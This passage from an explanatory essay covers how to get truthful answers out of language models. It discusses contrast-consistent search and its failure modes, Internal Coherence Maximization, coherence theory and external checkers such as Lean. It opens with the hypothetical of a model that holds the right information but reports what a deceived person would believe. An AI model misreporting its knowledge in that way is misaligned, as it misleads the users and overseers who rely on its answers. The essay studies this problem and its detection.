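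Consistency checks don't distinguish the two strategies, because a deceived person can have perfectly consistent beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes the diamond is safe can also believe that no thief has taken it and that there is no need to call the police. A system that imitates this person could give all these answers in its generating mode and accept them all in its judging mode. Here the model has the right information but reports something else, whereas with the imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA, it may have learned the myth itself.

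It is unclear how likely this is in practice. A model that predicts human beliefs has to represent them, which may be harder than reporting its own information. But language models begin their training by predicting what people write. The small models that Gekhman and colleagues studied contained information about right answers that they did not output, but this was mostly a failure of recall, so it doesn't show that a model was selecting answers to match what people believe.

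### Searching for truth by consistency

One possible solution is to ignore what the model says and look for its knowledge in its internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Was Obama born in Honolulu? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity for each statement and outputs a probability that it is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", training minimizes

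(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes a classifier that avoids contradiction by answering 50% to everything. The training uses no correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers, which suggests the activity held information the answers didn't.

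Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the formula unchanged, so training can't determine which end of the scale means "true" without one further piece of information. More seriously, many properties besides truth come in consistent pairs. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any way of dividing the questions into two groups gives a classifier with a perfect score. If half the prompts end in "banana" and the rest in "shed", a classifier can call "Yes" true after "banana" and "No" true after "shed". For each question, it gives one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0, so the probabilities add up to 1 with no uncertainty.

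This proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added random words like these to film reviews, and the classifiers often learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the classifiers often learned to detect her opinion. The added text was artificially prominent, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen with ordinary prompts. But Alice's opinion is a simple version of what a person would believe, and nothing in the method favored the truth over it.

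*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a model's outputs instead of its internal activity. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels for a large set of examples. The model should be able to predict each label from the others, and the labels shouldn't contradict one another. The model then trains on these labels. On three tasks, including TruthfulQA, this worked about as well as training on correct labels.

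The same paper includes a test designed to make Internal Coherence Maximization fail. The researchers made pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the word "sun", and always counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate a poem's quality with mentioning the sun. The method finds a concept that the model already associates with the task. That concept may be truth, but it could instead be what people would say, if that comes more naturally to the model, since labels based on people's beliefs are also consistent with each other.

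Success on TruthfulQA is some evidence that the method doesn't just favor widely shared false beliefs, although people often correct these myths in writing. The researchers also had models guess the gender of a blog's author, which models do much better than people. Their method elicited more of this ability than prompting with human labels. This shows that coherence can recover abilities that people lack, but the task has no clear, widely shared false belief that the model could have reported instead.

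*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of all the model's answers, so maximizing coherence favors answers that are already likely under the model. According to the theory, a model trained on a very large amount of text is the best available starting point because it comes closest to the distribution that produced the data. The paper describes the whole process as semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent answers uses no labels. In this account, the method's information about truth comes from the earlier training, so it should work best where the training text is a good guide to truth and be less trustworthy where most writers were wrong.

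### Checkers outside the model

Some answers can be checked by a computer, which avoids all these problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No person could reliably check that much by reading it, and asking Claude whether the proof was correct would have added little. The two communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

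Lean applies fixed rules of logic and is not trained on human writing, so it doesn't share Claude's misconceptions. In terms of acceptance rates, f is practically zero. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows, but a rejection may mean only that one step is missing. Consistency checks are the reverse, since a failure proves that there is an error and a pass proves little. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

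Nie and colleagues mention proof checkers, program tests, and checks that a physics answer obeys conservation laws as stronger alternatives to their validators. The last two are less conclusive than proof checkers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Forecasts can be checked against the outcome of the event, but the outcome comes too late to help anyone who had to act on the forecast.

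A checker can rarely settle the whole answer to a question in history or mythology, but it may still cover part of it. Wrong answers that passed the UQ validator often cited works that don't exist. The validator used models that reasoned about an answer without searching the web. Looking up each reference in a library catalog would have caught many of these errors, regardless of how another model judged the answer.
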